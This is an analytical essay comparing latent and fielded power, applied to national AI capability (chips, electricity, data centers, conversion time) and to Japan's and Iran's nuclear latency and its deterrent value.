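# Latent and fielded AI power in judging the balance between states

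## Latent power, fielded power and the layers of AI capability

An analyst can judge a state's power in artificial intelligence (AI) by its fielded capability or by its latent power. Fielded capability consists of working systems that the state can use now, which in AI means the trained models that its army, ministries, laboratories and companies already run. Latent power is the stock of resources from which the state could build a capability it does not yet have. For AI, these resources are chips, data centers, power stations, factories and skilled people.

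One country can lead in fielded AI power while another leads in latent power. American companies release the best AI models, as Straight Arrow News reported in *The US is winning the AI race* (2026), but China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, and future models will need a lot of electricity. CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, finding that capability and capital favor the United States while cost and industrial capacity favor China. Which country is ahead then depends on how quickly China could turn power stations and factories into working models, and on whether anything would hinder it.

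### Why wealth is not force

Students of international relations know an older version of this problem. Mearsheimer (2001), in the chapter *Wealth and Power* of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, separated latent power from military power. Latent power, for him, is the "socio-economic ingredients that go into building military power", chiefly wealth and population. Military power is the army a state actually has, with the air and naval forces that support it. Governments watch both. American leaders worried about Soviet growth and the Sputnik satellite because of what the Soviet economy might later produce. But Mearsheimer holds that the balance of power at any moment is largely the balance of forces, which is why he refused to call Japan a great power despite its wealth. (Japan is also the standard example of a country that could build nuclear weapons and has not.)

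Even latent power is hard to measure. Britain and Russia had similar gross national products between 1815 and 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew, so the Russian state had far less left over for rifles and railways. Mearsheimer therefore looks for "mobilizable wealth", the part a government can spend on its forces. He estimates it for 1816 to 1960 by giving equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. Total resources can also overstate a country's latent AI power. Data centers can't use a country's whole electricity supply, for example, because homes and factories already use most of it.

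Mobilizable wealth does not turn into military force at a fixed rate. Mearsheimer gives three reasons, the simplest being that states convert different shares of their wealth. Britain held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers between 1840 and 1860 but kept a small army, because a large one would have struggled to cross the Channel and fight on the continent, and continental armies would have struggled to invade Britain. The United States was rich enough to be a great power by 1850 but did not start building forces to match until 1898. Governments also limit their forces because they fear wrecking the economy, as Britain did in the 1930s, or because rich allies provide part of the defense.

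States also differ in how efficiently they turn wealth into military power. By 1942 Germany had overrun so much Soviet territory that its economic advantage was more than three to one, and it devoted slightly more of its national income to the war (63 percent against 61). Yet that year the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks and Germany built 9,200. Mearsheimer attributes this mainly to the Soviet economy being better organized for mass production. His figures don't account for the quality of the tanks. Still, it is hard to explain how the poorer country built more than twice as many if wealth converts into arms at a fixed rate.

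His remaining reason is that states buy different kinds of force. Britain put much of its money into the navy before the First World War, so it had few divisions to send to the continent despite its wealth. Even forces in the field do not determine who wins. Napoleon's invasion force of 1812 outnumbered Russia's front-line armies by 449,000 to 211,000, but the campaign destroyed it.

The idea that water held Britain and the United States back is weaker than the rest of this account. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of the book, found little support for it in theory or history, and wondered whether the two states simply had no interest in expanding. The same difficulty arises with any state's unused capacity, because it is often hard for an outsider to tell whether the state is unable to convert it or does not want to.

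### From power stations to working models

Mearsheimer could manage with two levels. AI needs more, because almost everything in it is a finished product for one industry and a raw material for the next. A chip is what a chip factory sells and what a data center consumes. Analysts call the whole chain the AI stack, and they cut it up differently. Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, counts energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications; he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, count eight layers, including raw materials, telecom networks and devices such as robots. People have no layer of their own on either list, though oiip's *The Great AI Game* (2026), from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, does put technical talent among the inputs. For comparing states,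 six layers are enough. From the bottom up:

1. People, electricity and industry. Researchers design the models, electricians and pipefitters build the halls that house them, and factories supply everything from turbines to refined metals. Nothing in the stack lies beneath this layer, and parts of it change slowly: Goujon and colleagues cite an average lead time of roughly eight years for rare-earth mines outside China.

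2. Chipmaking tools and fabs. A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips, using machines that print, deposit and etch circuits on silicon. It draws on the layer below for engineers, very pure materials and electricity. It also depends on the toolmakers after the sale, since machines without servicing and spare parts degrade and eventually fail.

3. Chips. AI chips carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and they supply compute, the computing capacity available to train and run models. A country gets as many as its fabs turn out or foreign suppliers will sell it. Each advanced chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that few firms can make. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, one unit being the rated performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

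4. Data centers. A data center wires thousands of chips into one machine and keeps them powered and cool. One Nvidia rack of 72 processors draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Without chips the building is an empty hall, and without electricity the chips are just stock in a warehouse.

5. Trained models. Data, researchers' skill and months of data-center time go in, and a file of numbers comes out. These numbers, the weights, hold what the model has learned. The most capable models at a given time are the frontier models.

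6. Models in use. A trained model does nothing until someone connects it to software, data and people with permission to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, separates the model from the system on these grounds: GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Running the system takes data centers all over again.

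The stack therefore uses compute for both training and inference. In training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and post-training then refines the result for particular uses. Inference is running the trained model, which happens every time someone asks it a question. More compute at this stage can produce better answers as well as more of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much recent progress to "reasoning systems", which work through a problem in intermediate steps before replying.

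Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how much human work OpenAI's inference chips could do. OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), which allows some 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from message counts gave about 20 trillion. Epoch settled on 19 trillion and divided by the number of tokens a person gets through in a working day. Eight hours of thinking at 380 words a minute comes to roughly 240,000 tokens, so the chips could do the work of about 80 million people. On software tasks, though, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day of human work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million.

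Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks the model could do. The 7 million figure is too uncertain to rely on. The structure of the calculation is more useful, because it implies that a state with the same model and half the chips gets about half the work.

Chips that are running today's model can't be used to build the next one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. A government that switched every chip to inference would field more AI capability this year but probably have a worse model next year than it otherwise would. OpenAI also rents nearly all its hardware, so counting chips by owner gives a different result from counting them by user.

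### Conversion time and the scarcest input

Conversion time is the time from a decision to build until the state can use the capability. It varies even for one kind of project. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build, while xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days, against a forecast of two years, as Epoch AI notes. When steps must happen in sequence, their times add up. When they run in parallel, they take as long as the longest step. In a hypothetical case, a country that spends four years building a fab, then one year making chips and half a year training a model has a conversion time of five and a half years. If it also starts building a power station on the first day, and that takes three years, the total is still five and a half years.

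Most layers need several inputs at once. When those inputs cannot replace one another, output follows the scarcest, the bottleneck input:

output = min(power available ÷ power needed per unit, chips available ÷ chips needed per unit, …)

Suppose a state has enough electricity for 10 gigawatts of data centers but only enough chips to fill one gigawatt. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts and came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. At that ratio, the state could power about 9 million H100-equivalents but has only about 900,000. It could double its output by doubling its chips, but not by adding more power. The nine spare gigawatts don't increase what the state can field now, but they are still worth having because, if more chips arrive, the state can use them without waiting for new power stations.

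Goujon and colleagues expect something close to this in China. They project that by 2030 it will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers with American hardware, but far too few advanced chips. Chip production also has its own bottlenecks. Even if Chinese fabs made all the processors in the most optimistic forecast, the number of finished AI chips would still depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which US export controls keep out of China. The scarcest input differs by country and by year. Energy, which Huang calls the binding constraint on AI, may well be theaforementioned constraint in the United States, where new projects queue for grid connections, but it is not in China.

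### Where the rule bends

The rule assumes that inputs cannot replace one another, but in AI some of them partly can. Better algorithms are the most important substitute. The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. An older estimate, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, was a factor of three. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for developers catching up, but it fits its trend to the model that used the least compute at each level of capability, so a few unusual models could change the result a lot.

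These rates make a large difference to conversion time. If a state has a tenth of the compute that a capability requires today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the state waits log 10 ÷ log r years. That is about 25 months at threefold, 15 months at sixfold and 7 months at sixtyfold, assuming the state gets the better methods. By then it has reached only today's capability, and a rival with ten times the compute has had the same improvements to work with. Better algorithms therefore help a state a good deal in reaching a fixed threshold, but much less in closing the gap with a rival.

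Algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in their forecasting model that spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress. The assumption is reasonable, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A state short of chips will therefore tend to find fewer of the algorithmic improvements that could make up for the shortage.

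A state can also make up for weak chips by using more of them, if it has the electricity. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. With such hardware, the 10-gigawatt state could match the compute of four gigawatts of Nvidia machines, provided its fabs could make enough chips. But rated performance overstates how much advanced compute such chips can replace. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that China was short of advanced compute while part of its weaker capacity sat underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand.

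How much a state's latent power should count therefore depends on two things, which are the same for a bomb program, a tank factory and an AI model. The first is how long conversion took, from the decision to build until the state could use the result. The second is what stopped conversion, if anything did, whether a missing input or a government that preferred to leave its capacity unused.

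## Japan's nuclear option and the time a bomb would take

Japan is the usual example of nuclear latency, which means having the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but not having built them. Japan has never tried to turn that ability into a bomb, so nobody knows how long it would take, and published estimates run from six months or less to at least ten years. Much of the spread comes from analysts timing different things, though they also disagree about what Japanese industry could do.

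### Plenty of plutonium, no warhead

Reactors make plutonium as they burn uranium, and a reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Only 9.9 tons was in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tons) and France (12.8 tons), where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. The total didn't change during the year because Japan neither separated nor burned any plutonium, but 1.3 tons returned to Japan from France as reactor fuel.

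This plutonium stock is not weapons-grade, although accounts of Japan's nuclear option often call it that. Weapons-grade plutonium is about 93 percent plutonium-239. Fuel that spends years in a power reactor builds up plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and greatly reduce the bomb's yield. Of the 9,911 kilograms in Japan, 6,637 are fissile (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together), or 67 percent. Even the purest category in the official figures, 113 kilograms at research facilities, averages about 80 percent fissile.

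Reactor-grade plutonium can still explode, however. In their 2013 study *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff cite a US Department of Energy finding that it could produce reliable weapons comparable to those made from weapons-grade plutonium, though they expect that using it would create new difficulties and take longer. They also quote an estimate that the plutonium in Japan at the time, slightly less than is there today, was enough for 1,000 weapons. Much of it belonged to a nominally private company, but a state agency held about two tons in Japan, and they estimate that this alone was enough for several hundred weapons.

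Japan could also make a bomb from uranium. Its enrichment plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, uses centrifuges to make reactor fuel, and similar machines can make highly enriched uranium for weapons. Samuels and Schoff think Japan would more likely take this route than use its plutonium.

Japan's space program supplies some of what a missile force would need. Its main launch vehicles, the H-II series, would make poor missiles because they burn liquid fuel. But Japanese engineers have worked on solid-fuel rockets since 1956, including the M-V, which could lift 1.8 tons. In 2011 they brought a rocket stage back into the atmosphere under control for the first time. Japanese researchers also have skills that bomb designers need, such as high-speed radiography, the physics of shocked metals and the shaping of explosives.

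Japan's gaps are mostly on the weapons side. Samuels and Schoff found wide agreement that Japan had no expertise in designing warheads, no reliable delivery vehicles, no command-and-control system for nuclear forces and nowhere to test a bomb safely. It also seemed to have little experience of working plutonium metal. The scientists with relevant skills were scattered among companies and laboratories and had little contact with defense planners, so a government that wanted a bomb would first have to assemble a weapons staff. Albessard's *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a paper for the French institute Ifri, still lists detonation, metallurgy and miniaturization among the technologies that Japan has not fully mastered.

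Plutonium is therefore far from the main limit on how soon Japan could build a bomb. Another ten tons from Britain would not shorten the time needed, while a team of experienced warhead designers might save years.

### Whether Japan is hedging

In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asks why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that analysts predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He mainly credits the political climate that the United States created. Some governments gave up their weapons programs, but others settled on what Levite calls nuclear hedging, a strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". A hedging government deliberately keeps open a fairly quick route to nuclear weapons without building them, and Levite's leading example is Japan.

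A country can be latent without hedging, for example if it builds enrichment plants purely to supply its power stations. Whether Japan hedges therefore depends on what its officials wanted, and Samuels and Schoff give a good deal of evidence about that. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had the cabinet's legal bureau declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense. Ten years later Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them into the country, but he privately called the principles "nonsense". A foreign ministry study of 1969 advised keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons whether or not Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it signed the next year.

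Takuya Kubo, a senior defense official, gave the most explicit reasoning in 1971. He thought nuclear weapons had little military use for a small and crowded country. But he wanted Japan to be able to develop "considerable nuclear armament capability at any time", so that the United States would worry about proliferation and go on protecting it. If Kubo was right, Japan's latent capacity was useful without any conversion at all, as leverage over an ally, and it only had to look convertible from Washington. (Whether latency also deters enemies is a separate question.)

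Albessard is more skeptical, arguing that nobody can prove that top Japanese officials coordinated a strategy of latency, and that official studies in 1968, 1970 and 1995 all found that the disadvantages of a bomb would outweigh the benefits. The oil crises of the 1970s also gave Japan a non-military reason to want a plutonium fuel cycle. Both accounts are probably partly right. Some officials clearly valued the option, but a government that badly wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly would have done more work on warhead design.

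### Where "six months" comes from

The most popular estimate is that Japan is six months away from a bomb. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, tried to trace this figure in *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (2006), a post on the website Arms Control Wonk. The earliest example he found was a 1986 Guardian article that quoted a "local expert". Several later writers repeated the figure or a similar one, but only Levite, who had put Japan within a few months of a weapon, offered any evidence. Levite cited a 1994 Sunday Times story about a British defense ministry report, but the story does not mention six months.

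Some writers give the figure as 183 days, which looks more precise but is just half a year. They attribute it to an unnamed Japanese politician or official, usually citing a Japanese magazine from 1995, but they disagree about which magazine. Lewis found nobody who had reproduced the original article or given a full citation, and he began to doubt that the article existed. The claim seems to have started in China. By 2005 Forbes was reporting that a defense official had said it "recently".

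Lewis concludes that the six-month estimate is false and contrasts it with two official ones. In 1967 American intelligence agencies estimated that Japan would need three to five years to develop a nuclear warhead for a ballistic missile, and a Japanese government study leaked in 2006 gave the same range. Both estimates are for a warhead that fits on a missile, so they can't refute the claim that Japan could set off one crude device in six months, though Lewis does show that the claim has almost no support.

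It is still in circulation. In Reuters' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), a senior lawmaker put a Japanese weapon as little as six months away. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, told the same reporters that Japan could build a device small enough for a missile within a couple of years. The two answers are compatible, because they describe different objects. Samuels and Schoff noticed the same problem in the older literature, where some studies time a single bomb and others an arsenal that could survive an attack. The estimates look less contradictory when sorted by what Japan would have at the end:

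| End point | Estimated time | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear device | Six months or less, up to a year | Short estimates in Samuels and Schoff; a lawmaker quoted by Reuters |
| A device small enough for a missile | A couple of years | Kavanagh, quoted by Reuters |
| A warhead for a ballistic missile | Three to five years | US intelligence in 1967, cited by Lewis |
| Trial production of a miniaturized warhead | At least three to five years | Japanese government study of 2006, cited by Samuels and Schoff |
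| A force that survives attack | At least ten years | Long estimates in Samuels and Schoff |

Official estimates in 1967 and 2006 both said Japan would need three to five years to build a bomb, even though in the years between it had built the largest nuclear power program of any country without nuclear weapons and accumulated tons of plutonium. Different people made the two estimates, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it is what one would expect if the time depends on developing the warhead and missile rather than on obtaining plutonium.

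The time needed also depends on the standard the weapon must meet. Lewis points out that an official asking for billions of dollars will want suitable material and a warhead and missile that work together, not the quick assembly from reactor fuel that a commentator can imagine. A force that could survive an attack would be even harder to build. Samuels and Schoff note that basing weapons at sea would be attractive to Japan but would require it to develop ballistic missile submarines, possibly nuclear-powered ones.

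The estimates also leave out the time it would take to reach a decision and overcome opposition to it. Power companies might lose their imported nuclear fuel if Japan built a bomb, so they would probably resist. Prefectural governors could refuse to host the work, and opponents would go to court. Samuels and Schoff doubt that any of these groups could stop a determined government, but the groups could certainly delay it.

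A conversion time is therefore meaningless without a defined end point. Similarly, a claim that a country is two years from a frontier AI model could mean that the model will exist in two years or that the country's army and ministries will be using it by then.

### The dangerous years in between

Rivals may act before a state finishes turning latent power into weapons. *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara, 2026) argues that a Japanese weapons program would give hostile states time to try to stop it before the first weapon was ready. Israel attacked Iraq's program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. China could begin with economic pressure, which it used after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.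 At that time, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood and restricted tourism. It could also crowd the disputed Senkaku Islands with coast guard and militia vessels, or strike the program with missiles that can reach all of Japan. Montgomery and Yoshihara concede that a strike could escalate badly and would require China to know where the key facilities were.

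Japan would still be in danger after building its first bomb. It would enter what some call a "valley of vulnerability", with a small arsenal facing rivals who have much larger ones and want to keep their advantage. China's stockpile grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. If Japan took ten years to build a force that could survive an attack, it would face a far larger Chinese arsenal than the one it had planned to deter. Spending on warheads might also leave less money for ships and aircraft, and nuclear weapons do little against economic pressure or blockades of small islands.

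The United States could shorten both periods by supplying technology and arms and by protecting Japan while it built its weapons. But the American strategists who favor nuclear-armed allies mostly want to reduce their country's burdens, and Montgomery and Yoshihara argue that such help would increase them.

The depth of the valley depends on how many weapons it takes to deter China. Some American advocates of a smaller US role abroad think that even a very small arsenal is enough unless it is extraordinarily vulnerable. Some Japanese analysts cited by Samuels and Schoff also expect that a modest force would make China hesitate. If they are right, Japan would need only a few well-hidden warheads, which it could have much sooner than a larger arsenal. Montgomery and Yoshihara reply by citing the political scientist Peter Feaver's observation that no country has relied on minimum deterrence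 for very long. This is weak evidence, because governments may have expanded small arsenals that were already deterring their enemies.

Their argument about the earlier window is stronger. Albessard largely agrees and finds it inconceivable that Japan could pursue a bomb without China, North Korea or Russia noticing or retaliating.

### The debate in Japan and current policy

The Japanese case for a bomb, or for a more open route to one, rests mainly on doubts about American protection. In December 2025 an unnamed adviser to the prime minister's office reportedly told journalists that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The lawmaker who gave Reuters the six-month figure wanted Japan to consider building them if trust in the American guarantee broke down. Noboru Yamaguchi, a retired lieutenant general who advises the government, said in the Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran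 Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* that he no longer believes in any kind of deterrence. The article argues that if Washington stops opposing nuclear weapons for its allies, Japan and South Korea can develop their latent capacity more openly without becoming diplomatic outcasts.

That would remove one drawback, but China would still have its reasons to interfere. As Montgomery and Yoshihara point out, the less Japan can rely on the United States, the more it may want a bomb and the less protection it will have while building one. It would be safer for Japan to improve its ability to build a bomb without building one, though perhaps not by much, since many Chinese analysts already believe that Japan is hedging.

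The government is more cautious. Takaichi told parliament in October 2026 that Japan still upholds the Three Non-Nuclear Principles but there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in its main security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relays a report in the newspaper Nikkei. The principles are national policy, but Japan is legally bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. In June 2026 international inspectors again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

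The revised documents are due in December 2026. The government is considering an exception that would allow nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies, the news agency Jiji reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). It is leaning toward the substance of a 2010 statement by former foreign minister Katsuya Okada about port calls by American ships. The government may also delete a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its rules on arms exports, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Neither change would permit Japan to make its own nuclear weapons.

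Submarines might do more to shorten the conversion. The governing Liberal Democratic Party wants an early study of submarines that can launch long-range missiles, and its coalition partner wants them to be nuclear-powered, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026). Even with only conventional missiles, such submarines would give Japan experience with one of the slowest parts of a survivable nuclear force to develop, without deciding to build a bomb.

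## Iran and the record of nuclear latency as a deterrent

The Japanese officials who valued nuclear latency mostly wanted leverage over the United States, an ally. Restraining an enemy is harder, but if latency can do that too, a state's ability to build nuclear weapons limits what its rivals dare to do even before it builds any, and an analyst who counts only finished warheads will underrate that state. Iran relied on latency as a deterrent for more than twenty years. Then Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war against it in February 2026.

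### How an unbuilt bomb might deter

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes three forms of latent deterrence. In one of them, deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if a rival attacks it. It doesn't have to threaten to use them, because the rival would be worse off facing a nuclear-armed enemy. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser made a threat of this kind in 1961, when he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them.

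Deterrence by delayed attack is a state's threat to build a bomb and then use it against its attacker. The delay may matter less than it seems, because governments tend to consider nuclear weapons late in a war. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert in 1969.

Deterrence by doubt works on rivals who can't be sure the state is still unarmed. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had started a crash program in August 1990 and hoped for a weapon by April 1991, but it never finished one. The coalition attacked anyway, so the case shows at most that uncertainty about a weapon can worry an opposing commander.

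Delay is the main obstacle to latent deterrence. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to see a future bomb as a punishment, or may expect to win the war or wreck the nuclear plants before the bomb is ready. Even an attacker who expects the punishment may discount it, especially if a successor will have to deal with it. Building a bomb is also expensive and may bring sanctions, so rivals may not believe the threat. And the program may provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an enemy's nuclear plants.

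A threat to build a bomb works only if it comes with a believable promise not to build one otherwise. Fuhrmann makes this point in words, but a small formula helps. Suppose a rival thinks that the state will get a bomb with probability p if attacked and q if left alone, and that this bomb would cost the rival C. The nuclear program then changes the rival's expected cost of attacking by

(p − q) × C

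Suppose, for illustration, that p is 60 percent and q is 10 percent. The program then adds half of C to the expected harm to the rival from attacking. But if the rival thinks q is 70 percent and that bombing would cut the chance to 40 percent, the result is negative, and the program becomes a reason to attack.

### The conditions for success

Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence can work under three conditions. One is that the state has working plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and that its rivals know about them. Such plants considerably shorten the time the state would need to build a bomb, because countries have taken about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of bomb material. Eighteen countries have tried to develop enrichment centrifuges, and only seven succeeded. They took an average of fifteen years to build a large plant, and Iran took twenty-one.

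The plants also make other governments think about a possible bomb. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built one about as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on bomb material, and only Argentina worried other governments. So two states with similar latent power can get quite different amounts of influence from it.

Fuhrmann calls producing this material by far the hardest step toward a bomb, but he mostly means a crude first device, while Japan's official estimates are for a missile warhead.

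Nuclear latency also deters only when the stakes are high, because nobody would believe that a state would build a bomb over a minor matter. Japan, for example, was not going to build one because Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace in 2006.

The remaining condition is restraint, meaning that rivals must believe the state will stay unarmed if they leave it alone (a low q in the formula). A government can reassure them by joining and complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, avoiding research on bomb explosives and not preparing a test site. Deterrence by proliferation depends on this reassurance. A state racing for a bomb might still deter by delayed attack or by doubt, but it runs a greater risk of being attacked first.

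### What the data show

To test the theory, Fuhrmann and his collaborators spent several years listing every enrichment and reprocessing facility they could find, from small laboratories to commercial plants. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries, Fuhrmann said in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), a talk on his book of the same name. By comparison, only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann distinguishes partial latency (laboratory work that could not supply even one bomb) from full latency (plants that could supply at least one).

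Fuhrmann (2025) also sorts the programs by intention in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*. He calls a program unrestrained if the political leadership has decided to develop the bomb, treats it as a high priority with broad domestic support and does not intend to reverse course. He counts other programs as restrained, even if they involve some interest in the nuclear option.

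The book's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024), examines fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. For foreign policy preferences, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He then estimated how that similarity changed after one of them gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant, using comparable pairs as a baseline. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years when the plant belonged to a restrained program, but 10 to 32 percent less similar when it belonged to an unrestrained one.

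He also says in the talk, without giving figures, that restrained states have fewer crises, that their rivals are less likely to build nuclear weapons, and that restrained US allies eventually get more American troops. He does not list fewer fatal disputes among these benefits. Unrestrained states deter less reliably and face a significant risk of preventive attack.

The voting result is interesting, but it is only indirect evidence about war, since a government can vote more like a rival at the United Nations and still be willing to bomb it. Countries also don't acquire enrichment plants or choose restraint at random, which creates a selection problem. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have American protection, which probably explains much of their safety. Comparing each pair of rivals before and after removes differences that stay constant, but it can't fully account for other changes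 that happen at the same time. If relations between two rivals were already improving, that could produce both a restrained program and friendlier votes.

Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. Deterrence depends on what rivals believe about a program, but he could code only what the latent state was doing, and officials in one government often disagree about another country's intentions. The case studies give more direct evidence of beliefs. A secret Brazilian document from 1978, for example, said that latency increased the country's bargaining power. But such documents show that governments with nuclear plants think the plants are useful, which is not surprising. Better evidence would be a case in which a rival planned an attack and called it off for fear of a future bomb.

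### Doubts about latency

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists who have also studied the historical record, are more skeptical. Fuhrmann quotes their conclusion that "latency by itself provides few security benefits", and they argue that it brings a greater risk of preventive pressure or coercion. An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that latent states were less likely to be targeted in disputes. Fuhrmann answers that neither study identified the conditions under which latency deters. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because latency could offer little protection on average and still help the states that handle it well.

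Tristan Volpe's argument is harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. Volpe holds that a latent state's bargaining power peaks at a middle level of capability, around the point where it can produce bomb material. Below that level, its threat to build a bomb isn't credible, and above it, other states don't believe its promise not to build one. In the formula, technical progress raises p at first, but q eventually rises to the same level. Volpe mainly studies how states extract concessions, though he suggests that deterrence may face the same trade-off.

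Fuhrmann replies that being technically closer to a bomb improves deterrence, as long as the state can still reassure others. So they disagree mostly about whether a state very close to a bomb can credibly promise not to build one. Japan's example suggests that some can, at least if they admit inspectors and have a powerful ally. Iran had neither to the same degree.

### Iran from leverage to target

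Iran halted a secret weapons program in 2003 and then concentrated on enriching uranium, according to Eric Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Brewer, a former American intelligence official, follows the program through the regional conflict that began when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. By then Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, and it had stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is below weapons grade but would work in a crude device. The nuclear program was part of Iran's defenses, alongside its missiles and allied armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

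For about six months Iran's nuclear latency seemed useful. The United States twice declined to censure Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear program. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear organization said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence. But the Biden administration also wanted to avoid a regional war. Even so, it struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a militia allied with Iran killed three American soldiers that month.

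Iran made its threat explicit in April 2024. Israel had bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran had fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in return. The officer in charge of defending Iran's nuclear sites then warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel responded with a small strike on air defenses that protected one of the sites. Some Iranian officials may well have taken this limited response as proof that the threat had worked.

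Over the following months Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two thirds of its rockets and missiles. On October 26 Israel destroyed Iran's best air defenses and much of its equipment for making missile fuel, but left the enrichment plants alone. Brewer attributes this restraint mainly to American opposition, and notes that Israel attacked the plants eight months later, when a different American president was willing to let it. He therefore doesn't consider the restraint the best evidence for latent deterrence in the conflict, though it could be read that way.

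By the autumn of 2024 Iranian officials had mostly stopped threatening to build a bomb, although Iran was in greater danger than in April. Brewer infers that they now thought the threats would invite an attack. Iranian scientists had quietly begun computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a weapon, and around the end of the year they reportedly explored faster ways to make a crude device. American officials said this work did not mean Iran had decided to build a bomb. But the work would have shortened Iran's conversion time, and it became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack.

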